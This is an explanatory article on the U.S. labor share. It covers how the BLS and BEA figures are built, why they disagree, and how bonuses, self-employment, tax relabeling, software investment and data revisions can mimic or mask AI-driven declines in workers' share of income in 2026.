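# Telling AI-driven shifts in labor's share apart from business-cycle artifacts

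## What is the labor share, and what has it done lately?

The labor share is the percentage of an economy's income that goes to workers as pay. If a country's businesses produce $100 worth of goods and services and pay their workers $60, the labor share is 60%. The remaining $40 goes to profits, interest, rent, taxes and the replacement of worn-out equipment.

For much of the twentieth century economists took this percentage to be nearly constant, and in 1939 John Maynard Keynes called its stability one of the most surprising and best-established facts in economic statistics. But the U.S. share dropped sharply after 2000, and in 2026 it reached its lowest levels since the official quarterly series began in 1947. The new lows came during an AI boom, and *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) reports that some researchers think AI is already squeezing workers'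 pay. The percentage also moves with bonuses, data revisions, inventories, tariffs, price jumps and the delay between a drop in output and the layoffs that follow, so a record low does not by itself show that AI has replaced workers.

### How the figure is built

The most quoted U.S. figure comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which each quarter divides what workers earned by the value of what businesses produced, both in current dollars. According to its 2017 article *Estimating the U.S. labor share*, these earnings, called compensation, cover all pay and benefits, including wages and salaries, bonuses, stock pay, and employer contributions to benefits and payroll taxes. Self-employed people aren't paid a wage, so BLS assumes they earn the same per hour as employees.

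The denominator of the labor share is value added, the value of what businesses produce minus what they buy from other businesses. A bakery's value added leaves out the flour, which is already included in the miller's. BLS publishes the share for the nonfarm business sector, about three-quarters of the economy. This sector excludes government and nonprofit organizations because statisticians estimate their output largely from what they pay their staff, which would push the share there toward 100%. It also excludes farms because their output is too volatile.

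A chief executive's salary and a cleaner's wage both count as labor compensation. The labor share can therefore rise while most workers fall behind, if the highest earners' pay grows fast enough.

### The identity behind it

Total compensation is hourly compensation times hours worked. The value of output is the quantity produced (real output) times its price. So:

labor share = (hourly compensation × hours) / (real output × output price)

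Dividing top and bottom by hours gives:

labor share = hourly compensation / (output per hour × output price)

Output per hour is what economists call labor productivity. Hourly compensation divided by output per hour is the unit labor cost, the labor bill for one unit of output. The price index for the sector's output is the output deflator. In those terms the labor share is simply the unit labor cost divided by the output deflator, and for small changes:

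growth of the labor share ≈ pay growth − productivity growth − price growth

This holds by definition. It is bookkeeping and contains no theory of why anything happened.

A bakery's workers cost $30 an hour and produce 10 loaves an hour, each worth $5 after the cost of ingredients. An hour of work yields $50 of value added, of which workers get $30, so the labor share is 60%. The unit labor cost is $3 a loaf, which is also 60% of $5. If a better oven raises output to 10.2 loaves an hour and nothing else changes, the share falls to 30 / (10.2 × 5), or 58.8%. If instead the price net of ingredients rises 2%, to $5.10, the share is 30 / (10 × 5.10), which is also 58.8%. A 2% pay cut, to $29.40, has the same effect. The labor share alone is therefore not enough to tell whether productivity rose, prices rose or pay fell.

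The result is a percentage change in the share, not a percentage-point change, so a 2% fall from 60% is a fall of 1.2 percentage points.

The identity uses the price of what businesses sell, whereas workers care about the price of what they buy, and the two can rise at different rates. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, hourly compensation rose 4.5%, or 1.0% after adjusting for consumer prices, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Output prices rose 4.1%, faster than consumer prices, so pay rose only about 0.4% relative to the prices of what employers sold, and this is the comparison that affects the labor share.

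### The record

In the version of the series the Bureau of Labor Statistics published in 2017, the labor share started at 65.8% in early 1947 and was still 63.9% in the first quarter of 2000. It fell below 60% in 2005 and to 56.0% at the end of 2011, then recovered to 58.4% by the third quarter of 2016. Money and Banking's *Labor's Declining Share* gives an average of 63% for 1947 to 2000.

Commentators often compare the labor share in early 2000 with the latest figure. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) did so in September, comparing 63.9% for the first quarter of 2000 with the 52.8% that BLS was then reporting for the second quarter of 2026. That drop of about eleven points somewhat exaggerates the decline, because the share spiked in the first quarter of 2000, from 61.8% one quarter earlier, before falling to 62.5% one quarter later. The two figures also come from different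 versions of the data. Measured from either neighboring quarter, the fall is nearer nine or ten points, which is still very large for a number that economists once called a constant.

Much of that fall happened long before anyone could have used generative AI at work. Marsh, Tran and Tuzemen (2018), in *Trends in the Labor Share Post-2000*, found that the share fell sharply from 2000 to 2010 and then stabilized. The drop over that decade was about six percentage points in the 2017 version of the BLS figures. The decline was not limited to the United States, as the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, reports falling labor shares in most of its members since the mid-1990s.

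The recent readings come thick and fast, and they need dates:

| Quarter | Labor share, nonfarm business | When BLS published it |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 53.8% | March 2026 |
| Q1 2026 | 54.1%, later 53.7% | first estimate, then revised |
| Q2 2026 | 52.9%, then 52.8% | August and September 2026 |
| Q3 2026 | 53.0% | November 5, 2026 |

In March, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reported that the fourth-quarter labor share was a record low. Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, reported that the initial estimate for the first quarter was also a record low. The Bureau of Labor Statistics announced another record low in August and September.

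The labor share fell in the third quarter. The November estimate put it at 53.0%, above the 52.8% previously reported for the second quarter, but the two figures aren't comparable. On September 30, the government's annual update of the national accounts revised output and compensation back to 2021. The third-quarter figure is the lowest in the revised series, so the second quarter must have been revised up from 52.8%. The labor share is proportional to unit labor costs divided by the output deflator. In the new tables, the index of that ratio is 0.944 for the second quarter and 0.937 for the third, which implies a second-quarter labor share of about 53.4%. The next estimate for the third quarter is due on December 8, 2026.

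A second official measure, which covers the whole economy, divides employee compensation by gross domestic income (GDI), the total income earned in producing the country's output. It was 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reported that 2026 is on track to be the first year below 50% since records began in 1929. Both measures are at record lows, but this one is lower than the BLS measure, partly because employee compensation leaves out the labor of the self-employed.

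### What pushed it down in 2026

The BLS tables include all three terms of the identity, so anyone can split the recent fall into its parts. The figures below are growth rates in percent. Single-quarter figures are annualized, so the actual change within the quarter is about a fourth as large.

| Period | Pay per hour | Output per hour | Output price | Labor share (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
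| Q4 2025 | 6.0 | 1.2 | 3.0 | +1.8 |
| Q1 2026 | 5.1 | 1.4 | 4.2 | −0.5 |
| Q2 2026 | 4.0 | 2.1 | 7.0 | −5.1 |
| Q3 2026 | 2.9 | 3.6 | 2.0 | −2.7 |
| Year to Q3 2026 | 4.5 | 2.1 | 4.1 | −1.7 |

The labor share fell in the second quarter mainly because prices rose quickly. Pay grew at a 4.0% rate and productivity at an ordinary 2.1%, but output prices rose at a 7.0% rate. Had prices risen at their 2025 pace of 2.4%, with the same growth in pay and productivity, the share would have fallen at a rate of only half a percent. The extra income showed up in corporate profits. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the national accounts, profits rose by $400.9 billion that quarter, after rising by $74.4 billion the quarter before.

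In the third quarter inflation eased, but the labor share still fell by about 0.4 point, this time because productivity growth sped up while pay growth slowed. One would expect this pattern if AI were letting firms produce more without paying more, but also if output had a good quarter and employers held back on raises. The identity cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

The full-year figures give less reason to suspect AI than the headlines do. Productivity grew 2.1%, slightly below its average of 2.2% since 1947. Only price growth was unusual. AI could still have held down pay by weakening demand for some kinds of worker, and it could have raised productivity in some industries while others lagged. But it is a much less natural explanation for a sudden jump in output prices.

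### Artifact, cycle or lasting shift

A fall in the labor share can be any of three things, and they call for different responses.

A measurement artifact is a change in the measured labor share that does not reflect a change in how workers and owners divide what they produce. One well-studied example is the treatment of the self-employed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics later found that its method for estimating their pay accounted for at least a third, and possibly half, of the drop in the headline share after 2000, while the rest of the drop was real. Data revisions can also produce artifacts. The September update added about half a point to the share for the second quarter of 2026, which is as large as many of the quarterly movements that make the news.

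A cyclical movement in the labor share is real but temporary. Workers get a smaller share of income for a while because output, prices and pay change at different times over the business cycle, the economy's swing between recession and expansion. After the recessions that BLS studied, the labor share fell by about 1.3 percentage points on average within three quarters, as output recovered before pay did. A dip is also cyclical if prices jump and pay takes a year to catch up.

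A lasting shift is a change in how production uses labor, or in how much of the proceeds workers can claim, that leaves the labor share at a new level after the effects of the business cycle have passed. AI displacement, in which AI does tasks that firms used to pay people to do, would be one such shift, but there have been others. The BLS method article reviews research that attributed about half of an earlier decline, across more than fifty countries, to cheaper investment goods, especially computers. Other work it covers pointed to purchases of labor-intensive inputs from abroad. Because lasting shifts can have causes other than AI, proving that one has occurred would not prove that AI caused it.

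Anyone looking for AI's effect on the labor share has to discount both measurement artifacts and cyclical movements, which are often both called "artifacts." A cyclical dip and a lasting shift look identical while they are happening, and the difference is whether the labor share recovers afterwards.

Unemployment would normally help to tell a cyclical fall in the labor share from a lasting one, but in 2026 it has made the question harder. In *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, the economist Jared Bernstein points out that in most business cycles before 2000 the share rose as unemployment fell, since scarce workers could bargain for more. This time the share has fallen while unemployment was low. He takes this as a sign that workers have been losing bargaining power for a long time and that the tax code and financial markets favor capital, and he does not expect the decline to reverse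 soon. But he accepts an estimate by Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick that about a third of the decline in the corporate labor share since 2000 reflects business owners relabeling their pay as profit for tax reasons.

Low unemployment counts against the usual cyclical explanation, in which many job seekers hold wages down, but not against every cyclical explanation. Prices can rise faster than pay at any level of unemployment, and they jumped sharply in the second quarter of 2026. Hiring Lab offers another cyclical explanation, in which firms hired heavily around 2022, output per hour slumped, and the strong productivity growth since then is partly a rebound that should fade.

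The return on capital offers evidence of a lasting shift. Michael Feroli, an economist at JPMorgan, found that the return for nonfinancial corporations was still high by historical standards in early 2026, and that it had moved to a higher level after the pandemic than before it, as Phillips reported. An increase that has lasted several years is hard to explain by one quarter's prices. But if the shift began with the pandemic, it started before most firms had any generative AI to use, which weakens the case that AI caused it.

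## Why do official labor-share figures disagree?

In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported a U.S. labor share of 53.8% for the third quarter of 2025. A month later, Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026) gave 51.4% for the same quarter. The figures differ because Fortune used the BLS measure for nonfarm business, while Axios used employee compensation as a percentage of GDI, from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA). The gap of 2.4 points is about five times as large as the half-point quarterly moves that lead to headlines about record lows. Anyone who compares an old figure from one series with a new figure from the other can mistake this gap for a collapse or recovery in labor's share.

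Economists can also mix up the series. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) attributes to BLS a fall in labor's share from 67.8% to 58.4% between 1987 and 2019, but its chart uses the Penn World Table, an international dataset that compares labor compensation with GDP. The 67.8% starting point is hard to reconcile with the BLS headline share, which averaged about 63% before 2000.

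### Three ratios

The BLS headline labor share covers the nonfarm business sector and includes an estimate of self-employed people's pay. It excludes government, nonprofits, farms and households, and therefore owner-occupied housing.

BEA's ratio counts the pay of all employees, including soldiers and hospital staff. BEA records self-employed earnings separately as proprietors' income, which is part of GDI and so appears only in the denominator. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Compensation of Employees* (2019), wages and salaries generally make up over 80% of compensation, and employer contributions to pensions, insurance and social insurance make up the rest.

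The corporate-sector share divides what corporations pay their employees by the corporations' value added. It requires no estimate of self-employed people's earnings, because the sector excludes sole proprietors and partnerships. Corporations produced about 57% of GDP in 2017. BLS publishes a similar share for nonfinancial corporations, which is labeled "for employees" on the St. Louis Fed's FRED data page *Nonfinancial Corporations Sector* (2025).

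| | BLS nonfarm business | Compensation / GDI | Corporate sector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay of business employees | numerator | numerator | numerator, corporations only |
| Government and nonprofits | neither | both | neither |
| Owner-occupied housing | neither | denominator only | neither |
| Self-employed | both, with estimated pay | denominator only | neither |

GDI includes housing because the national accounts treat people who live in their own homes as landlords who rent to themselves. This adds a large sum to the labor share's denominator and almost nothing to its numerator. The American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, points out that including housing therefore biases the labor share downward, while including government biases it upward.

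A toy economy with made-up numbers shows how far apart the three ratios can be:

| Part of the economy | Value added ($ million) | Pay of employees ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 850 | 510 |
| Self-employed people | 150 | 0 |
| Government | 140 | 120 |
| Owner-occupied homes | 110 | 0 |
| Total | 1,250 | 630 |

The corporate share is 510 / 850, or 60%. The BEA ratio is 630 / 1,250, or 50.4%. For companies and the self-employed alone, employee pay would be 51% of income. Adding government raises the ratio to 55.3%, and adding housing lowers it to 50.4%. These two effects nearly cancel, so almost all of the gap between BEA's 50.4% and the BLS figure depends on the self-employed. Calculating the BLS figure also requires their hours worked.

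Including farms makes little difference to the measured change in labor's share. In the third quarter of 2026, the share for all business fell at an annual rate of 2.9%, according to FRED's *Business Sector* (2026), against about 2.7% for nonfarm business. The corporate figures differ more. Based on the unit labor costs and prices that the Bureau of Labor Statistics published in August 2026, the share for all business rose at an annual rate of about 3.9% in the first quarter of 2025 and then fell at 4.1%. The nonfinancial corporate share, in a version from September 2025, moved in the same directions but by less, rising at 2.0% and then falling at 3.0%.

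### The self-employed

A plumber who owns a van and tools earns one sum for both the work and the use of the equipment. *Three Measures of Labor's Share* (Mullin, 2019) describes proprietors' income as a combination of pay and a return on investment, and no official record separates the two. Jared Bernstein, a former self-employed musician, writes in his newsletter, econjared, that his meager earnings felt like earnings rather than profits, but that wages and profits are harder to tell apart for someone who owns a hedge fund or a medical practice.

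Because BLS credits the self-employed with employees' hourly pay, its formula is simple. If C is employees' compensation, H is their hours, S is the hours of the self-employed and Y is the sector's output in current dollars, then:

labor share = (C + (C / H) × S) / Y = (C / Y) × (1 + S / H)

What the self-employed actually earn does not appear in the numerator at all.

Suppose that employees in the toy economy work 17 million hours at $30 an hour, which gives the $510 million, and that the self-employed work 4 million hours. BLS would credit the self-employed with the same $30 an hour, or $120 million of pay, which makes the labor share (510 + 120) / 1,000 = 63%.

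Another method is to assume that proprietors' income (P) splits between labor and capital in the same proportion as all other income. The labor share is then C / (Y − P). In the toy economy this is 510 / 850, or 60%, so $90 million of proprietors' income counts as labor income.

One can also estimate the capital income of the self-employed first. Companies in the toy economy earn $340 million on $3,400 million of capital, a return of 10%. If the self-employed own $400 million of vans, tools and premises, the same return would give them $40 million. The other $110 million of their income then counts as pay for their work, and the labor share is (510 + 110) / 1,000, or 62%.

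A difference of a point or two between methods wouldn't matter much if it stayed constant, but it can change. Suppose that a generation later the self-employed earn the same $150 million in half the time, because consultants have replaced shopkeepers. The BLS share falls from 63% to 57%, while the other two methods still give 60% and 62% because neither uses hours. The six-point fall comes from the drop in hours and isn't evidence of a change in how income divides between labor and capital. The BLS method can also overstate labor's share. If the self-employed had worked 6 million hours, BLS would have credited them with $180 million of pay out of an income of $150 million, which implies that their vans and tools earned negative $30 million.

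Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin (2013), in *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share*, found that this kind of error explained about a third of the decline in the published share over the previous 25 years. The alternative measures were well below the headline share for decades and met it in the late 1990s, according to a summary on MR Online, so the headline share fell more over that period.

The correction still left a decline of a bit over four percentage points, according to Money and Banking. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2016), summarizing work by the economist Roc Armenter, described an even simpler check that ignores proprietors' income altogether. This version of the share is also stable from 1950 to about 2001 and then drops. Because it leaves out the self-employed, errors in estimating their pay cannot explain the drop.

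The BLS method could also hide AI displacement. Suppose companies in the toy economy use AI to produce the same output with 1 million fewer hours of work, and the people they lay off work those hours as freelancers for $15 an hour. Employees' pay falls to $480 million and total output rises to $1,015 million. The corporate share falls from 60% to 56.5%, but the BLS share falls only from 63% to 62.1%, because BLS would credit the new freelancers with $30 an hour, twice what they earn.

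### Owners who report their pay as profit

Bernstein's figure for how much of the decline comes from relabeled pay traces back to *The Rise of Pass-Throughs and the Decline of the Labor Share* (Smith, Yagan, Zidar and Zwick, 2022). The paper covers the corporate-sector share, which fell from 62.9% in 1978 to 57.9% in 2017.

Their explanation starts with taxes. An ordinary U.S. company, or C corporation, pays corporate tax on its profits, and its owners pay tax again on dividends. Wages are deductible, so an owner who also runs the company pays less tax by taking wages instead of profit. In 2017 this saved a high earner 7.1 cents on the dollar. An S corporation pays no corporate tax, and its profits "pass through" to the owners' personal tax returns. Those profits are exempt from the taxes for Medicare and other social insurance, so a high-earning owner saved 3.8 cents on the dollar by taking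 profit instead of wages. Tax law requires such owners to pay themselves a "reasonable wage", but that standard is loose, according to Platypus Economics, the economist Justin Wolfers's newsletter. A 1986 tax reform made pass-through businesses much more attractive, and their numbers have grown since.

To measure how much pay is relabeled as profit, Smith and colleagues followed 183,000 firms that switched from C to S corporation between 2000 and 2012. In the year of the switch, labor payments fell by 2.29% of sales and reported profits rose by a corresponding amount. Changing tax status does not change how a firm produces, so the researchers interpret the shift as relabeled wages. It was largest in small firms and absent in firms with sales above $100 million. Weighted by firm size, the shift was 1.22% of sales. S corporations sold $8.12 trillion in 2017, so about $99 billion of their profits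 were really pay. Counting that amount as pay would add 0.89 percentage points to the corporate labor share.

Partnerships needed a separate correction because they are outside the corporate sector. Many law firms, consultancies and investment funds that might once have been corporations are now partnerships, and they pay out far more of their income for work than the average corporation does. Smith and colleagues moved the growth in partnerships since 1986 back into the corporate sector, which increased its labor income by $716 billion and its value added by $1.07 trillion. Together, the two corrections raise the 2017 labor share from 57.9% to 59.5% and shrink the decline since 1978 from 5.0 points to 3.4. About 32% of the decline therefore came from tax-driven changes in how businesses organize and report their income.

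If the firms that switch are the ones with the most to gain, the method overstates relabeling at other firms. But the estimate could also be too low, because the researchers count only 41.9% of partners' income as pay, while some others assume 70% for all proprietors. Relabeling explains about 26% to 40% of the decline, depending on the assumptions.

The S corporation gap opened right after 1986, and the partnership correction made little difference until the late 1990s. In the corrected series, the labor share was stable through the 1980s and 1990s, and the whole decline came after the early 2000s. Relabeling therefore hid the earlier stability, but correcting for it still leaves a substantial fall since then. The relabeling bias of 1.6 points over 39 years averages about 0.04 points a year. That is far too small to explain a fall of nearly a point in the year to the third quarter of 2026,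 unless a change in tax law suddenly sped up relabeling.

Relabeling income also affects the other official ratios. When the owner of an S corporation takes profit instead of wages, compensation falls and output doesn't, so both the BLS and BEA shares fall. When a law firm becomes a partnership, the partners' income drops out of BEA's numerator. BLS adds some of it back by valuing the partners' hours at employees' average hourly pay, which is a small fraction of what a partner at a large firm makes.

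Stock pay creates a similar bias among employees. Gains on some stock options count as wages when employees exercise them, but gains on "incentive" options count as capital gains and never enter compensation. Marginal Revolution's *Capital Gains Can Be Labor Income* (2026) quotes research on U.S. manufacturing in which adding stock pay to cash wages cut the decline in labor's share since the 1980s by 32%. Official compensation already includes some stock pay, so the correction to the official figures would be smaller.

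### Software and research as investment

For most of the twentieth century, the U.S. national accounts treated software, research and film production as running costs, like electricity. BEA reclassified software as investment in 1999, then research and development and artistic originals, such as films, in 2013. Statisticians call these assets intellectual property products.

Suppose a company's sales, minus the cost of its purchases, come to $100. It pays its staff $60, of which $5 goes to programmers who write software for the company's own use. Under the old rule, the labor share is 60%. The new rule also counts the $5 of software as output, so value added is $105 and the share is 57.1%. If the company later moves some staff into programming, so that $10 of the same payroll goes into software while sales hold steady, the share falls to 60 / 110, or 54.5%, under the new rule but stays at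 60% under the old one.

BEA applied its new rules to past decades, so the series has no sudden break. It slopes downward because investment in software and research has grown faster than the rest of the economy. Dongya Koh, Raül Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Yu Zheng concluded in 2020 that this effect explains the entire long-run decline in the U.S. labor share. *Alternative Facts Regarding the Labor Share* (Atkeson, 2020) disputes their conclusion.

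Whether the measured fall in labor's share is an artifact depends on how one defines the term. The software helps the company for years, so accounts that left it out understated what the company produced. On this view, the old 60% was distorted, and the fall under the new rules reflects a real shift toward income from ownership. But the new rules also count all of the extra $5 as income to the owners. If the programmers accepted lower wages in exchange for shares in the company, some of that $5 was pay for their work, and the measured fall is too large.

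Estimates of how much of the decline in labor's share comes from measurement can't simply be added up. In one, the self-employed account for a third of the decline. In another, taxes account for a third, and in another, software accounts for all of it, so the total is well above 100%. The estimates cover different periods and parts of the economy, and they overlap. For example, a consultant's partnership income complicates both the BLS estimate of self-employed pay and the corporate share.

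Spending on AI software and research counts as investment under the same rules. A boom in this spending widens the gap between labor's share under the new rules and under the old ones, even if AI has not taken over any tasks from workers.

### Gross and net shares

All three official ratios are gross, meaning their denominators include the income businesses need to replace what wears out. Subtracting this depreciation gives a net share, which measures how workers and owners divide the income left to spend.

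The distinction between labor's gross and net shares matters most when companies buy equipment that doesn't last. Suppose a business adds $100 of value a year, pays its workers $60 and needs $10 to replace worn-out equipment, leaving its owners $30. The gross share is 60%, and the net share, which subtracts the $10 from value added, is 60 / 90, or 66.7%. Now the business buys $25 of servers that last five years and add $5 of value a year, just enough to replace them. The gross share falls to 60 / 105, or 57.1%. The net share stays at 66.7%, because the workers still get $60 and the owners still keep $30.

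The Tax Foundation, a think tank that generally favors lower taxes, removed depreciation and taxes, including tariffs, from the 2026 figures. This left about $23.7 trillion of private-sector income in the second quarter, and the foundation found that labor's share of it was within its historical range. ITIF, a technology-policy think tank, similarly argues that a smaller share for workers doesn't necessarily mean a larger share for corporate profits, since there are many other kinds of income.

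Corporate profits took most of the share of income that workers lost over the long run. Axios reported that employee compensation fell from 58% of gross domestic income (GDI) in 1980 to 51.4% in the third quarter of 2025, a loss of 6.6 points. Corporate profits rose from 7.2% to 11.7%, a gain of 4.5 points, or about two-thirds of labor's loss. The other 2.1 points went to the rest of GDI, including depreciation.

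The net share can understate AI displacement. Suppose the same business uses its new servers to replace workers instead of to produce more. Output stays at $100, pay falls to $55 and depreciation rises to $15. The gross share drops five points, to 55%, while the net share drops only two, to 64.7%. The $5 that workers lost goes to replacing servers, so the owners are no richer. The gross share is therefore the better measure of whether production needs less labor, though the net share better shows whether owners are gaining at workers' expense.

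Depreciation is also an estimate, because no transaction records it. BEA calculates it from assumptions about how fast each type of equipment loses value. If AI servers become obsolete sooner than BEA assumes, the accounts will overstate net income and understate the net labor share.

### GDP and GDI

GDP, which adds up spending on the country's output, should equal GDI, which adds up the income earned from producing it. But BEA estimates the two from different data, and they usually differ a little. BLS builds its measure of business output from GDP and its measure of nonfinancial corporate output from incomes.

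The headline labor share divides compensation, measured from income data, by output, measured from spending data. If the estimate of GDP is 1% too high, the whole error ends up in business output, because BLS calculates it by subtracting separate estimates for government, nonprofits and households from GDP. Nonfarm business is 76% of GDP, so its output would be about 1.3% too high. At a true share of 53%, the published figure would be about 0.7 points too low, a larger error than many quarterly changes that make the news.

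A ratio that takes both its parts from the income side avoids this mismatch, but it is still affected by revisions. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports a share 1.8 points below the 51.4% that Axios had reported for a year earlier. The BLS share fell by only about 0.9 points over the same year in revised data. BEA published its annual revision between the two GDI readings, so part of the 1.8-point difference may come from the revision.

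### False trends and constant gaps

A measurement bias creates a false trend in the labor share only if the bias grows or shrinks over time. A method that always puts the share three points too low will still measure a two-point fall correctly.

| Source of the gap | Can it create a false trend? | How fast? |
|---|---|---|
| Government and housing | Only if their weight in the economy changes | Slowly |
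| Estimated pay of the self-employed | Yes, if their hours or earnings change relative to employees' | Over years |
| Pay relabeled as profit | Yes | About 0.04 points a year from 1978 to 2017; faster after tax changes |
| Software and research as investment | Yes, while they grow faster than other output | Over years; faster in an investment boom |
| Depreciation | Yes, as companies shift to short-lived equipment | Over years; faster in an investment boom |
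| Gap between GDP and GDI | Not usually a lasting one | Within a quarter, and revisions can reverse it |

When labor's share falls for only a few quarters, as in 2026, the main possible causes are the gap between GDP and GDI and the investment boom. The nonfinancial corporate share can help rule out the first, because its output is measured from incomes. It also needs no estimate for the self-employed, so if it falls as much as the headline share, neither the GDP-GDI gap nor that estimate is the cause. It can't rule out the investment boom, because heavy spending on software and servers lowers the corporate share too, and an AI boom would bring that spending whether or not AI was replacing workers.

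## How far can bonuses, stock pay and data revisions move one quarter?

The numerator of the labor share can also be wrong for a few quarters at a time. When BLS first publishes a quarter's labor share, the government does not yet know how much employers paid in bonuses and stock that quarter, and it takes about five months to find out.

### From payroll survey to wage census

BLS takes most of its compensation figures from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which bases its first estimate of a quarter's private wages on the monthly payroll survey, in which employers report jobs, hours and regular pay. The survey includes overtime but leaves out bonuses and gains on stock options. It covers only a little over half of total earnings, according to BEA's *What new data lead to the sometimes large revisions in wages*.

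The wage census is the better source. Employers report their total wages to state unemployment-insurance agencies every quarter, and these reports cover about 97% of employees on nonfarm payrolls. They include bonuses, severance and option gains. When the census data arrive, BEA seasonally adjusts them and replaces the survey-based estimate with them. Until 2002 it did this only once a year.

BEA's first estimate in effect assumes that bonuses grow as fast as regular pay, because the survey leaves bonuses out. BEA starts from the latest quarter covered by the wage census and raises that total by the growth in jobs, hours and hourly pay that the survey shows. Suppose an industry's last census total was $100 billion, made up of $95 billion in regular pay and $5 billion in bonuses, and the survey then shows 1% growth. BEA's estimate for the next quarter is $101 billion. If regular pay rose to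 $95.95 billion but bonuses fell to $4 billion, the true total is $99.95 billion, and the estimate is about 1% too high.

The error also spreads forward. An unusually large bonus quarter raises the base for every later estimate until the next census arrives.

### When workers earn pay and when they get it

In principle, BEA records pay in the period when workers earn it. If a bank pays a bonus for 2025 in February 2026, the bonus should count toward 2025. The wage census, however, mostly records pay when employers pay it.

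In a normal year, the delay between when workers earn bonuses and when they receive them does not change the annual total. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) gives the example of workers who earn $100 of bonuses every year and get half of it the following year. Each year's payments consist of $50 from that year and $50 from the year before, which still adds up to $100. When BEA has evidence that the usual pattern has changed substantially, it can make an accrual adjustment, which moves pay back to the period when workers earned it.

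BEA almost never moves pay from one period to another. FRED's *Total wages and salaries, BLS* (2025) lists this adjustment for each year from 1982 to 2024, and it is zero in every year since 1992. The annual figures would show bonuses moved from January to the previous December, but not pay moved between quarters of the same year.

Employers paid some bonuses early at the end of 2012 because they expected income tax rates to rise. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Personal Income Rises in December* (2013) put these bonuses at an annual rate of $15 billion in November and $30 billion in December. BenefitsPRO's *Personal income, savings increased in February* (2013) reported that wages then ran $15 billion below normal in January and February. That $45 billion swing from December to January is enough to explain the whole $42.7 billion drop in private wages in January. But the accrual adjustment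 is zero for both 2012 and 2013, so the annual accounts record these bonuses in the year employers paid them.

In an economy of about $16 trillion, the early bonuses raised labor's share by about 0.1 point in the fourth quarter, much less than the half-point moves of 2026.

### Why seasonal adjustment doesn't fix it

Bonuses cluster around the end of the year. ADP Research found that 13% of bonus recipients are paid in December, 9% in November and 9% in January. A delay of a few weeks can therefore move a bonus from the fourth quarter into the first.

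Statisticians remove regular patterns by dividing each quarter's pay by a seasonal factor, which they estimate from other years. This works as long as bonuses come at the usual time and are the usual size.

Suppose employers pay $100 billion of regular wages every quarter and $4 billion of bonuses, all in the first quarter. Seasonal adjustment scales the first quarter down from $104 billion to the quarterly average of $101 billion and the other quarters up from $100 billion to $101 billion, so pay looks flat. Then, one December, employers pay $1 billion of the next quarter's bonuses early. Unadjusted pay is now $101 billion in that quarter and $103 billion in the next. With the same seasonal factors, the adjusted figures are about $102 billion and $100 billion.

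If output is steady, labor's share is 53%, and employers move a quarter of one percent of a year's pay a few weeks earlier, into the previous quarter, the share rises to 53.5% in that quarter. It then drops to 52.5% in the next, a fall of one percentage point.

A change in the size of bonuses has a similar effect. If employers cut bonuses from $4 billion to $3 billion without changing the payment date, adjusted first-quarter pay falls by 1%, although full-year pay falls by only 0.25%. The labor share drops by half a percentage point in the first quarter and recovers in the second.

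If the new pattern persists, statisticians gradually build it into the seasonal factors. This also changes the adjusted pay figures for past quarters, sometimes long after the last employer has reported.

### Stock pay and severance

Stock pay ties the measured labor share to the stock market. Many companies give employees options, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. BEA counts the gain on ordinary options as wages when employees exercise them. International guidelines recommend counting options when companies grant them, but BEA lacks the data to do so. Restricted shares similarly become taxable pay when the employee gains full ownership, valued at that day's price.

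Suppose an engineer receives options in 2022 to buy 1,000 shares at $20 each, and exercises them in 2026. If the shares are worth $100, the accounts show $80,000 of wages in 2026. If they are worth $60, the accounts show $40,000. The engineer did the same work either way, most of it before 2026. Rising share prices at AI companies could therefore raise labor's measured share while AI replaces workers elsewhere, and a stock-market slump could lower it without any change in how firms use labor.

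Severance also counts as wages. The international guidelines would leave it out, but the wage data don't separate it from other pay. Suppose that on the first day of a quarter, an employer lays off a worker who earns $25,000 a quarter and pays six months' severance at once. The wage census shows $50,000 for that quarter and nothing afterward. The payroll survey shows the lost job but not the severance. In a wave of layoffs, whether AI or a recession caused it, the first estimate of wages would fall too far, and revising it with census data could turn the fall into a rise.

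### From errors in pay to points of labor share

Because BLS measures output from spending data, a revision from the wage census changes only the numerator of the labor share. If the share is 53% and compensation turns out to be 1% higher, the share becomes 53% × 1.01, or about 53.5%. Wages are a little over 80% of compensation, so a 1% error in wages alone moves the share by a little over 0.4 percentage points.

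BEA's ratio of compensation to GDI is about half as sensitive, because GDI includes compensation. Suppose compensation is $49.60 of every $100 of GDI, and BEA raises it by 1% without changing its estimate of profits. Compensation is now $50.10 and GDI is $100.50, so the ratio rises by a quarter of a point, to about 49.85%. If the extra 1% is instead a bonus that companies paid early, profits fall by the same amount and GDI doesn't change, so the ratio rises by the full half point.

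Revising a quarter's annualized pay growth by one percentage point changes the level of pay by about 0.25% and the labor share by about 0.13 percentage points.

### Two quarters and their revisions

On March 5, 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that hourly compensation had grown at a 5.7% rate in the fourth quarter of 2025. By March 24 the figure was 6.3%, and Allwork.Space's *U.S. Productivity Slows To 1.8% While Labor Costs Jump* (2026) described it as a sign of cost pressure on employers. On June 4 the Bureau cut the figure to 3.7%. The estimates of output and hours did not change, so the whole revision came from pay.

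The wage census is the likely reason. The Bureau of Economic Analysis usually adds the fourth-quarter census to the accounts with its second estimate of first-quarter GDP, which it published on May 28 as *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 1st Quarter 2026* (2026). This is an inference from the timing, since neither agency itemized the change in wages.

The census can also raise the estimate of pay. On March 5, BLS estimated that unit labor costs fell at a 1.8% rate in the third quarter of 2025. Less than three weeks later, it estimated that they rose at a 1% rate (Gabriel, 2026, *US Labor Costs Rise More than Thought*). Productivity growth for that quarter was the same in later releases, so this revision also came from pay.

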